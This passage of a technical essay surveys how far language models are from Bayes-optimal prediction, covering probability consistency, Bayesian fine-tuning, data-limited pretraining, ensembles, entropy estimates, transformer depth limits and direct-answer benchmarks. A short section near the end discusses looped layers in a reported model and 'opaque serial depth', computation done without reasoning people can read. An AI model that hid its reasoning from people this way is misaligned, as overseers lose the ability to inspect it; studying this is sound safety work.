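The KL divergence from the reference fell from about 1.5 bits to about 0.001. Across all runs, using code brought both the divergence and the loss of task success close to zero. When the researchers instead told Gemini not to simulate, it gave Luminase and Somatoplexin zero probability. If either protein had been the answer, Gemini's log loss would have been infinite, and no later evidence could have raised that protein's probability above zero.

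So recent models struggle with these tasks mostly because of the calculation, which they can do by writing out steps or running code. But the prompts had already put the problem into numbers. In ordinary text, a predictor also has to work out which hypotheses are possible and how well each explains what it has read.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

ProteinWorld scores the probabilities that models write down, while the coin test scores the probabilities they give to tokens. If a model writes that the chance of rain is 70%, it might have given the tokens "70%" a probability of 0.99 or 0.2. Log loss depends only on the token probabilities. An optimal predictor of text bases these on how likely the author is to write each number, and the most likely number may not be the right chance of rain.

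Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model's uncertainty about the answer to a task can be higher or lower than its uncertainty about the next word. A model might be certain that the answer to a question is Paris but divide its probability among "Paris", "The" and "It" as the first word of the reply. It can also be nearly certain of the next word but unsure of the answer. A model that states posteriors accurately may therefore still fall far short of the optimum when it predicts text.

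Stated probabilities can change from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens when priced at the stated probabilities. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. If each bet paid $1 for a correct prediction, someone who bought both at those prices would spend $1.23 and get back $1.

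When the questions came in separate chats, the models broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. The researchers counted any inconsistency, however small, so these rates don't measure the size of the errors. When the questions came in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. But a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can stay consistent by subtracting it from 100%, so consistency within a chat is weak evidence that the model has a stable estimate.

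### Learning from an optimal model's guesses

Further training can also improve updating. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested models as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the simulated user preferred. It had to infer how much the user cared about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The 624 possible users were few enough for a program to calculate the exact Bayesian probability of each.

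The program's accuracy on new sets of flights rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Guessing would give 33%. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters stayed at 37%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose only from 45% to 51%. The best of the original models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, went from 45% to 58%. Asking the models to write out their reasoning or extending the conversation to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference, though these models are older than the ones that did well in ProteinWorld.

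Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on example conversations. In one version the assistant in the examples always chose the user's preferred flight. In the other, the Bayesian program played the assistant, so many of its early recommendations were wrong. For Gemma 2, the accuracy after the final round was:

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
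| Correct choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The models were trained only on flights, so the other two columns show that the improvement carried over to new tasks. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also did better with the Bayesian guesses, though Qwen's advantage on web shopping was only 69% to 66%.

Training on the program's guesses works better than training on the correct choices, even though some of the guesses are wrong. With unlimited data, training on the correct choices should also lead to good forecasts, since expected loss is lowest when the model gives each flight its posterior probability of being the user's choice. But there were only ten conversations per user, and the guesses are probably a less noisy guide to using the evidence. Each guess depends only on the evidence so far, whereas the correct choice in the first round depends on preferences that the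 conversation hasn't yet revealed.

The experimenter's prior matters here too. The Bayesian program treated all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely, including those that favor expensive flights. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people, the original models did well from the start, because most people prefer cheaper flights and this matched the models' priors. But these models still didn't improve over the rounds, which a different prior can't explain as easily. The models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses did improve, and they beat the program itself with human users. The program assumed that people's choices would match their stated preferences, but they didn't always.

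Accurate recommendations don't show that a model works out the user's preferences and then acts on them. In October 2026 Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using the same task and trained models. Gemma 2's recommendations matched the Bayesian program's 84% of the time after training on the program's guesses, and 69% after training on correct choices. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version.

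The researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from both models' internal activity, but more accurately from the model trained on Bayesian guesses. They then altered that activity to represent a different preference. The model trained on guesses scored 77% for responding correctly, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. The other model scored 52%, close to chance, so it seemed to make little use of the estimates.

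Applying the exact decision rule to the decoded estimates raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the other model. The first model was already using its estimates almost optimally, so most of its remaining errors came from the estimates.

Information that researchers can decode from a model may play little part in its behaviour. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that several ordinary language models have a direction in their internal activity that tracks the uncertainty of their predictions. Removing this direction from single layers of one small model, Pythia-410M, disrupted this tracking but did not damage the model's updating to a comparable degree.

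## How much more a fixed body of text could teach

On natural text, researchers can only put limits on how far a model's loss is above the optimum. A better predictor trained on the same text gives a lower limit on this gap, and an estimate of the text's entropy gives an upper one. For example, a model with a loss of 3.75 nats on text with an entropy of 1.9 nats has a gap of at most 1.85 nats. The actual gap is smaller, because even an optimal predictor would have a loss above the entropy if it learned from finite data.

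### More from 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss can go with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing power. They started with the usual approach to scarce data, which is to train on it several times and enlarge the network. Both steps eventually made the models worse by causing them to overfit, or learn quirks of the training text that new text doesn't share. The best loss with this approach on new text from the same source was 3.75 nats per token.

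Weight decay counters overfitting by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step, so that only weights the data keep supporting stay large. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for a network with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for networks with 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, larger networks always did better, and the loss closely followed

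loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size roughly halves the distance to 3.43, so that is the estimated limit for ever larger single models.

They then trained several networks of the same size on the same tokens and averaged their logits, the scores that go into softmax. The networks in this ensemble differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Three networks with 300 million parameters each were enough to bring the loss below 3.43, and they estimated that adding more would lower it toward a limit of 3.34. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay made each network overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27. Also making the networks larger lowered it to 3.17.

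| Recipe, all on the same 200 million tokens | Loss (nats) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger networks | 3.75 | measured |
| One 300-million network, strong weight decay | 3.57 | measured |
| Eight 300-million networks | 3.32 | measured |
| One 300-million network taught by those eight | 3.36 | measured |
| Ever larger single networks | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Ever more 300-million networks, tuned | 3.27 | extrapolated |
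| Ever more and ever larger networks | 3.17 | extrapolated |

The measured rows give the most reliable lower bound on the usual recipe's gap, 3.75 − 3.32 = 0.43 nats. The extrapolated limit would raise this to 0.58 nats, but nobody has built a predictor that reaches that limit.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. To match the best ensemble they trained, which had five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, it would need 3.75 times as much.

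The fourth row of the table comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The researchers sampled text from the ensemble of eight and trained a new network on a mixture of this text and the original tokens. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network, at an eighth of the ensemble's size. A network with 300 million parameters can therefore predict 0.21 nats better than it does after direct training on the same tokens, so at least that much of its gap came from the training method rather than its size.

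The benefits also appeared in a larger model. Kim and colleagues continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens.

It is harder to tell whether the improvement matters for models trained on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that every recipe's loss fell in nearly the same way, as a constant plus A/D^α for D tokens, with α between 0.23 and 0.24. On such curves, the better recipe saves the same fraction of the data at any scale, but its advantage in nats shrinks as D grows. If the curves still held at 10 trillion tokens, the 0.58-nat difference would fall to about 0.05 nats.

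### Further gains in 2026

Later experiments have lowered the loss on fixed data again, so the recipes of 2025 had not reached the optimum either. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update. Reducing it from 512 to 64 cut the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 nats, with the other main settings tuned at each size. Updates based on fewer sequences are noisier, which seems to delay overfitting. Packing the documents into new sequences on every pass and applying weight decay to the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) lowered the loss further, to 2.946 nats.

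That is a gain of 0.18 nats with no extra text and no larger network, but training takes longer because small batches allow less parallel work. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, could need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss this way.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict each text twice, once normally and once with random tokens in the context hidden. A model can't rely on a memorised phrase when part of the phrase is missing. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens with strong weight decay had a loss of 3.347, and adding this method lowered it to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, the method lowered the loss about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text would.

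The largest reported reduction in training data comes from qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens.

Some gains don't show how much more a fixed text could teach, because they bring in information from outside it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues used one language model to rephrase another's training documents up to 32 times each. Adding these versions to the original 200 million tokens lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41. Inserting explanations between parts of each document worked even better, equivalent to having 1.8 times as much text. But the model that wrote the additions, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens. The researchers give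 reasons to expect similar gains from a generator trained on only the original 200 million, but they didn't train one.

Training can also leave facts in a corpus unused. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang (2026) let models look up passages from their training data while answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, this raised scores about as much as using five times the training compute. The figure is based on test scores, so it can't be converted into a gap in nats.

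### Averaging networks and averaging over a posterior

An ensemble resembles a posterior average because it combines the predictions of several networks that all fit the training text. The members should agree where the text determines the answer, but they may disagree elsewhere, and the average is then less confident than a typical member. This would explain why members that overfit more can make a better ensemble, since averaging cancels mistakes that differ between members.

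A posterior average, however, is an average of probabilities, while averaging logits takes the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible and two ensemble members give the first one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01. The average of these probabilities is 0.405. The geometric means for the two tokens are 0.089 and 0.445, which add up to 0.534, so the rescaled probability of the first token is 0.17. A single member that gives a token a probability near zero can therefore lower the ensemble's forecast much more than it could lower a posterior average.

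Averaging logits still has a guarantee. If Z is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, the ensemble's loss is

members' average loss − log(1/Z).

Geometric means never exceed ordinary ones, so Z is at most 1 and the ensemble is never worse than its average member. In the example it saves log₂(1/0.534) = 0.90 bits, whichever token comes next. This saving depends only on how much the members disagree, so it doesn't measure the errors they share.

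*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses this to split a model's loss above the entropy of the text into a visible part, which averaging removes, and an invisible part, which remains. The researchers measured both in several families of public models, mostly with ensembles of two. The invisible part shrinks faster as models grow. In one family, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 30% and the invisible part by 45%. Averaging should therefore remove a larger share of the loss above the entropy in larger models. The exact shares depend on the entropy of the text, which the researchers had to assume. The invisible part also includes loss due to finite data, so it isn't the same as the gap to Bayes-optimal prediction.

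The members of an ensemble also aren't draws from a chosen posterior. They share one network design, their parameters are whatever training produces, and their predictions are weighted equally. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to the average prediction of models trained this way, which need not be the posterior average for any sensible prior over text.

There is some evidence that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, behaves roughly like drawing from a posterior. Mingard and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, treated randomly chosen weights as a prior. For small classification tasks, they estimated how likely random weights that fit the training data were to produce each function, and compared this with how often training produced the same function. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, although training settings such as batch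 size also mattered. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a great deal of computation to sample from the posterior of modest-sized networks. Ensembles' predictions were closer to the posterior average than those of a popular approximation that needs little computation, but they didn't match it.

Neither study tested language models, and both used priors over network weights. Even perfect sampling from the resulting posterior would give optimal predictions only if the prior suited text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also warn about ensembles that save compute by having members share most of their training and separate only near the end. The later the members separate, the less they disagree, so methods that explore only weights near those of one trained network miss much of the uncertainty.

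### Estimating the entropy of English

Ensembles give a lower limit on the gap, but an upper limit requires an estimate of how unpredictable text really is. Claude Shannon made the classic estimate in 1951. A person saw 100 letters of a passage, with spaces but no punctuation, and guessed the next letter until they got it right. Shannon recorded only the number of guesses. Anyone who guessed in the same order could rebuild the passage from those numbers, so the entropy of the text can't be higher than the entropy of the numbers.

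Suppose the person needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%. The upper limit is then 0.92 bits per letter. Shannon also derived a lower limit,

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i,

where qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses. Here it is 0.48 bits, but it holds only if the person always guesses in order of the true probabilities. Shannon's results for English were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

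Counting guesses ignores how confident the person was. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet instead. Each player divided their capital among 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and received 27 times the stake on the symbol that came next. A player who always puts half their capital on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5 each time, and log₂ 27 − log₂ 13.5 = 1 bit, the log loss of giving that symbol a probability of ½. Betting therefore measures a person's log loss directly, and over a long text this can't fall below the entropy. Cover and King arrived at roughly 1.3 bits per letter.

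A language model's loss also gives an upper limit on the entropy, without requiring a human to play the guessing game. The entropy depends on how much of the text the predictor has seen, so Shannon's figures for 100 letters of context may not hold for a model that reads thousands of words. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how models' losses fall as the context lengthens and uses this to estimate how the entropy falls.

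### The constant in scaling laws

Upper limits on entropy can't put a ceiling on the gap. That takes a lower limit, and for natural text no method gives one without strong assumptions. Researchers usually extrapolate instead. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the losses of many models of different sizes with the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit, the loss approaches E, which they interpreted as the entropy of natural text. Their estimate was 1.69 nats per token. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, they got 1.82. The constants in Kim and colleagues' curves for growing amounts of data, 1.89 to 1.96, have the same interpretation if each recipe would become optimal with unlimited data and computation.

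No model in these experiments has a loss near E, so the estimate of E depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Xu and colleagues' 20 runs without hidden tokens show how much that shape matters. They trained models of five sizes on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens and fitted several formulas to the results. "Chinchilla" is the formula above. "Quanta" and "SoftQ" let the benefit of more data depend on the size of the model.

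| Formula | Typical error (nats) | E from all 20 runs | E without the five 400-million-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.027 | 2.11 | 1.63 |
| Quanta | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The formula that fits best implies that text is almost fully predictable in the limit. When fitted without the 400-million-token runs, it implies that text is fully predictable in the limit, yet it still predicted the losses of those runs to within 0.01 nats. For an infinitely large model trained on 400 million tokens, Chinchilla and SoftQ give nearly equal losses of 2.81 and 2.83. At 10 trillion tokens, they give 2.15 and 1.02. A good fit within the tested range is therefore very weak evidence about the entropy of text.

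The choice of constant also changes the rest of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without a constant, and the estimated exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted a shared constant to two kinds of model, described it as a structural assumption, and tested how much the conclusions depended on it.

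For program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found a substantial constant term with the Chinchilla formula and one close to zero with another formula. The paper favours a value near zero, partly because a long enough stretch of text occurs only once in a dataset and so has only one continuation there. That is true of the dataset, but the programmer who wrote the file could have continued it differently, and the entropy of the source includes that uncertainty.

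Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, one of the most recent estimates, and repeated their analysis with values from 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is about one character of English, so that range is 0.38 to 0.48 bits per character, below Shannon's lower figure of 0.6. Their values aren't directly comparable with Shannon's, because web pages contain repeated menus and notices and the models use much longer contexts.

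### People against small models

An often-repeated figure puts human perplexity at 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. The figure of 12 is an estimate of the perplexity a model would need to write convincingly, not a measurement of how well people predict text. It comes from a 2017 paper by Shen, Oualil and colleagues, *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They had people rate how human the sentences completed by various models seemed, plotted these ratings against the models' perplexities, and extended the curve to the rating of real sentences. This was a long extrapolation, because the best model had a perplexity of 33.6 and less than half the rating of real text.

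In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) used an online game in which 60 players guessed each next token in passages of web text, seeing the right answer after every guess. The players were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%.

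Guessing the likeliest token doesn't test a full forecast, so a second game estimated people's log loss. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. Each of 54 players saw the start of a text and two candidates, the real next token and one sampled from the small model GPT-2, and chose one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%. If h(x) is the probability people give to token x and y is the real next token, then

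h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)],

where the sum runs over all tokens, including y. If two other tokens are each half as likely as the real one and the rest are negligible, h(y) is 1/(1 + ½ + ½) = ½. The researchers estimated the sum from the sampled tokens, assuming that all players had the same beliefs. People's perplexity came out higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

It is debatable whether this comparison is fair to people. The players had spent only hours on an unfamiliar game, whereas human champions at chess or Go have years of training. They also had to guess how a tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the difference in accuracy shrank considerably, though they couldn't tell how much of this came from tokenization. The second game penalises people who are bad at stating probabilities, even if they know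 which token is likelier. But its method also tends to underestimate perplexity, which favours the players. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that practised people might beat some small models, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones.

Another objection is that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does, so prediction is the wrong measure of skill with language. Shlegeris and colleagues agree that writing and prediction are different tasks. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor must give suitable probabilities to all possible continuations, including those with rare names and odd formatting.

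A model can beat people at prediction and still be far from the optimum. GPT-Neo-125M outguessed every human player in the study by Shlegeris and colleagues, who also measured its perplexity on held-out passages from the Pile, the corpus it was trained on. It scored about 29, while GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus, scored about 12.5. The difference is 1.2 bits per token, so GPT-Neo-125M was at least roughly that far from the optimum.

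## Predictions that need more computation than a model has

The Bayes-optimal predictor has unlimited computation, so it can work out the exact consequences of every hypothesis before it predicts a token. A transformer sends each token through the same number of layers, whether the next token finishes a common phrase or a long calculation. Some optimal predictions take more steps than those layers can perform, and on these the model will fall short of the optimum however much text it trains on.

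### A generator with a secret seed

Pseudorandom generators show how large this gap can get. These programs use a fixed recipe to expand a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose everyone knows the recipe of a generator that turns 128 bits into 1,000. Someone picks a seed by flipping a fair coin 128 times, and a text lists the 1,000 output bits but not the seed.

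The optimal predictor runs the generator on every possible seed and forecasts each bit from the seeds that still match the text. At first, about half of these seeds give a 1 as the next bit, so the predictor's loss is about 1 bit per step, and each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After roughly 128 bits, only one seed is left, and the predictor forecasts the rest with almost no loss. Its total loss is at most 128 bits, because it gives the actual string a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁸, the prior probability of the true seed.

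No computer could do this by brute force. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 11 trillion years. There is also no shortcut if the generator is secure, which means that no feasible program can reliably tell its output from coin flips. On 1,000 real coin flips, any predictor has less than one chance in a million of a total loss of 980 bits or less. If a feasible predictor regularly had a loss that low on the generator's output, its loss could be used to tell that output from coin flips. So any feasible predictor loses about 1,000 bits, which is about 872 more than the optimum.

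This example assumes that secure generators exist, an assumption modern cryptography relies on. If they do exist, then P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

If the seed comes first in the text, a feasible program loses 128 bits on the seed and can compute everything after it. The optimal predictor's total loss is the same whether the seed comes first or last.

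### Hashes before their inputs

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) used similar cases to argue that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can choose an input, compute its hash (a scrambled version of it) and write down the hash followed by the input. To predict the input, a model would have to reverse the hash, which is practically impossible. Yudkowsky's other example is a list that gives the product of two primes before the primes.

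Suppose a text contains a passphrase and its 256-bit hash, and the passphrase is equally likely to be any of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The optimal predictor has a total loss of 100 bits whichever comes first, because the probability of the pair doesn't depend on the order. A feasible predictor that can compute hashes also has a loss of 100 bits if the passphrase comes first. If the hash comes first, its loss is about 256 bits on the hash and another 100 on the passphrase.

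Optimal prediction can therefore require more ability than the text's author had. Yudkowsky made this point in response to the argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A critic in the comments agreed that this argument is wrong.

The same critic denied that we can infer much about what a trained model will learn from the difficulty of its task. Trying to predict lottery numbers, for example, doesn't make people able to do it. A system with limited resources does best to use them where they reduce its loss most, and reversing hashes is a very poor use of them. Partial progress toward reversing a hash function usually doesn't reduce the loss, so training has no small improvements to build on. The model will instead learn to give each of the 16 possible characters of a hexadecimal hash the same probability, and to predict the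 input as if the hash weren't there. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers.

Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. Yudkowsky notes that people may spend hours or days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token.

### What one pass can compute

Within a single pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 rounds of attention in a row before it makes a prediction. Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, which is also the number of steps that must happen one after another.

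TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without first generating intermediate steps. The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, using majority gates for the averages that attention takes over the whole input. They assume that the number of digits in each of the network's internal values grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

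Widening a fixed-depth transformer's layers is not a practical way to take it beyond TC⁰. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width would probably have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

These results restrict transformers only if some useful problems lie outside TC⁰. Most theorists believe that some do, but Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it as open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, discusses a limit that Chen and others proved in 2024 without assuming that such problems exist. But for a 28-layer model from the Qwen family, that limit applies only to prompts of more than about 10^(10³⁴) tokens.

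All these theorems concern inputs of growing length. For any fixed length, a large enough network could store every answer, so we can't tell from the theorems which problems a particular model will get wrong.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom one. By writing 1,000 tokens, a 60-layer model can run a chain of calculations up to 60,000 layers deep. Little information gets through each time, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. For an input of length n, the known results are:

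| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Also any task that requires tracking a fixed number of states |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results in the last two rows by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the current symbol, attention adds up the machine's earlier moves to get its position, then retrieves what the machine wrote the last time it was there. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and hand-chosen weights, so it doesn't show that training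 would find this method.

### Shuffled cups and long multiplication

Suppose a text describes five cups in a row, then a long series of swaps, and finally names the cup in first place. The optimal predictor has no loss on that name, while one that can't follow the swaps has a loss of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Following the swaps means tracking which of 120 possible arrangements the cups are in.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer can't handle every task of this kind in one pass unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and lets circuit depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps is one of the hardest such tasks, so a transformer can't do it in one pass either unless the two classes are equal. The task becomes easy when the model can write out its steps, because it can record the new order after every swap (ABCDE,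 BACDE, BCADE and so on).

A model can track n swaps of cups in fewer than n sequential steps, because it can combine neighbouring swaps before it knows where any cup is. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 amounts to one rearrangement, which moves the first cup to third place and the next two forward one place. Each round of combining halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that depth growing as the logarithm of the input's length also lets transformers determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, which is probably impossible at fixed depth. Real models have dozens of layers, which might be enough for long shuffles if they learned the right method in training.

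Multiplication is different because it is in TC⁰, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers could in principle multiply numbers of any length in one pass. But it would have to do a lot at once. The school method for two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, followed by additions with carries. The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it is easier to predict than the first, which can depend on every digit. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002. A model that can't do the whole calculation could have almost no loss on the last digit but a loss of nearly log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits on a digit in the middle.

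How well a model can predict an answer depends partly on whether the text shows the working first. An invoice gives the total without the steps, so the model has to compute it in one pass. In a textbook solution, most of the calculation is already written out before the answer, which leaves the model less to compute. Working that comes after the answer doesn't help the model predict it.

### Answers with and without written steps

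Kurtulush had three open models from 2024 answer the same mathematics problems both directly and with written reasoning. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written steps | MATH, direct | MATH, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14% | 74% | 5% | 63% |
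| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 23% | 91% | 17% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 40% | 94% | 32% | 87% |

Scores for direct answers fell as problems needed more steps in a row, while scores with written reasoning hardly changed. On two multiple-choice tests made up largely of factual questions, written reasoning raised scores by less than 5 percentage points.

Lack of practice at giving direct answers is unlikely to fully explain why the models did badly on them. In a 2021 experiment that Kurtulush cites, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K after training on solutions with steps, but 5.2% after training to give the final answer alone.

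Recent models can do much more in one pass. In December 2025 Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. It got 45% right when it had to answer at once and 90.6% with written reasoning. Greenblatt also generated arithmetic problems such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

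where // means dividing and rounding down. Five of the six operations here form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before: −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and finally 2,034. Opus 4.5 answered 46% of these problems correctly without writing anything down.

By September 2026 direct answers had improved again. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives these scores for two OpenAI models without written reasoning:

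| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The researchers estimate that Astra can immediately answer about half of the problems that take people 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate for Astra is very rough. Astra did so well on many of the tests that the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed it would score zero on them. Without these, the estimate would be 2.5 hours.

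Part of Astra's improvement may come from looped layers. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that Astra runs each token through some of its layers more than once, which allows more sequential steps between written tokens. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. The scores alone can't separate the effect of looping from that of better training.

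Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring this kind of hidden calculation by a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without intermediate steps that people can interpret. Looping increases this depth, but ordinary written reasoning doesn't.

### Why filler can help

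Extra tokens can improve a direct answer even when they contain no working. When Greenblatt put five copies of each competition problem in the prompt, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Adding filler instead, either the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of meaningless Latin, produced the same increase. On the arithmetic problems, ten copies of each problem raised the score from 46% to 60%.

The effect of repeating the problem or adding filler varies between models. GPT-4 didn't benefit measurably from either. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score rose from 53% to 68% with repetition but fell to 32% with filler. On competition mathematics, 500 filler numbers raised Astra's score from 77% to about 89%.

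Filler can't make the chain of steps longer, because the experimenter chooses it in advance and it therefore carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom. But it gives the network more positions at which to work on different parts of the problem at the same time, and the final position can collect the results. Repeating the problem also lets the model process every word again, this time after it has seen the whole problem.

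These gains suggest that one forward pass gives models too little parallel computation as well as too few sequential steps. Still, filler closed only about 6 of the 45 points between Opus 4.5's direct answers and its answers with written reasoning. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the longer chain of steps that written reasoning allows, and some from the chance to notice a mistake and try another approach. Greenblatt also cautions that filler might help only with the arithmetic in the problems.

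### When a model can't trust its own calculation

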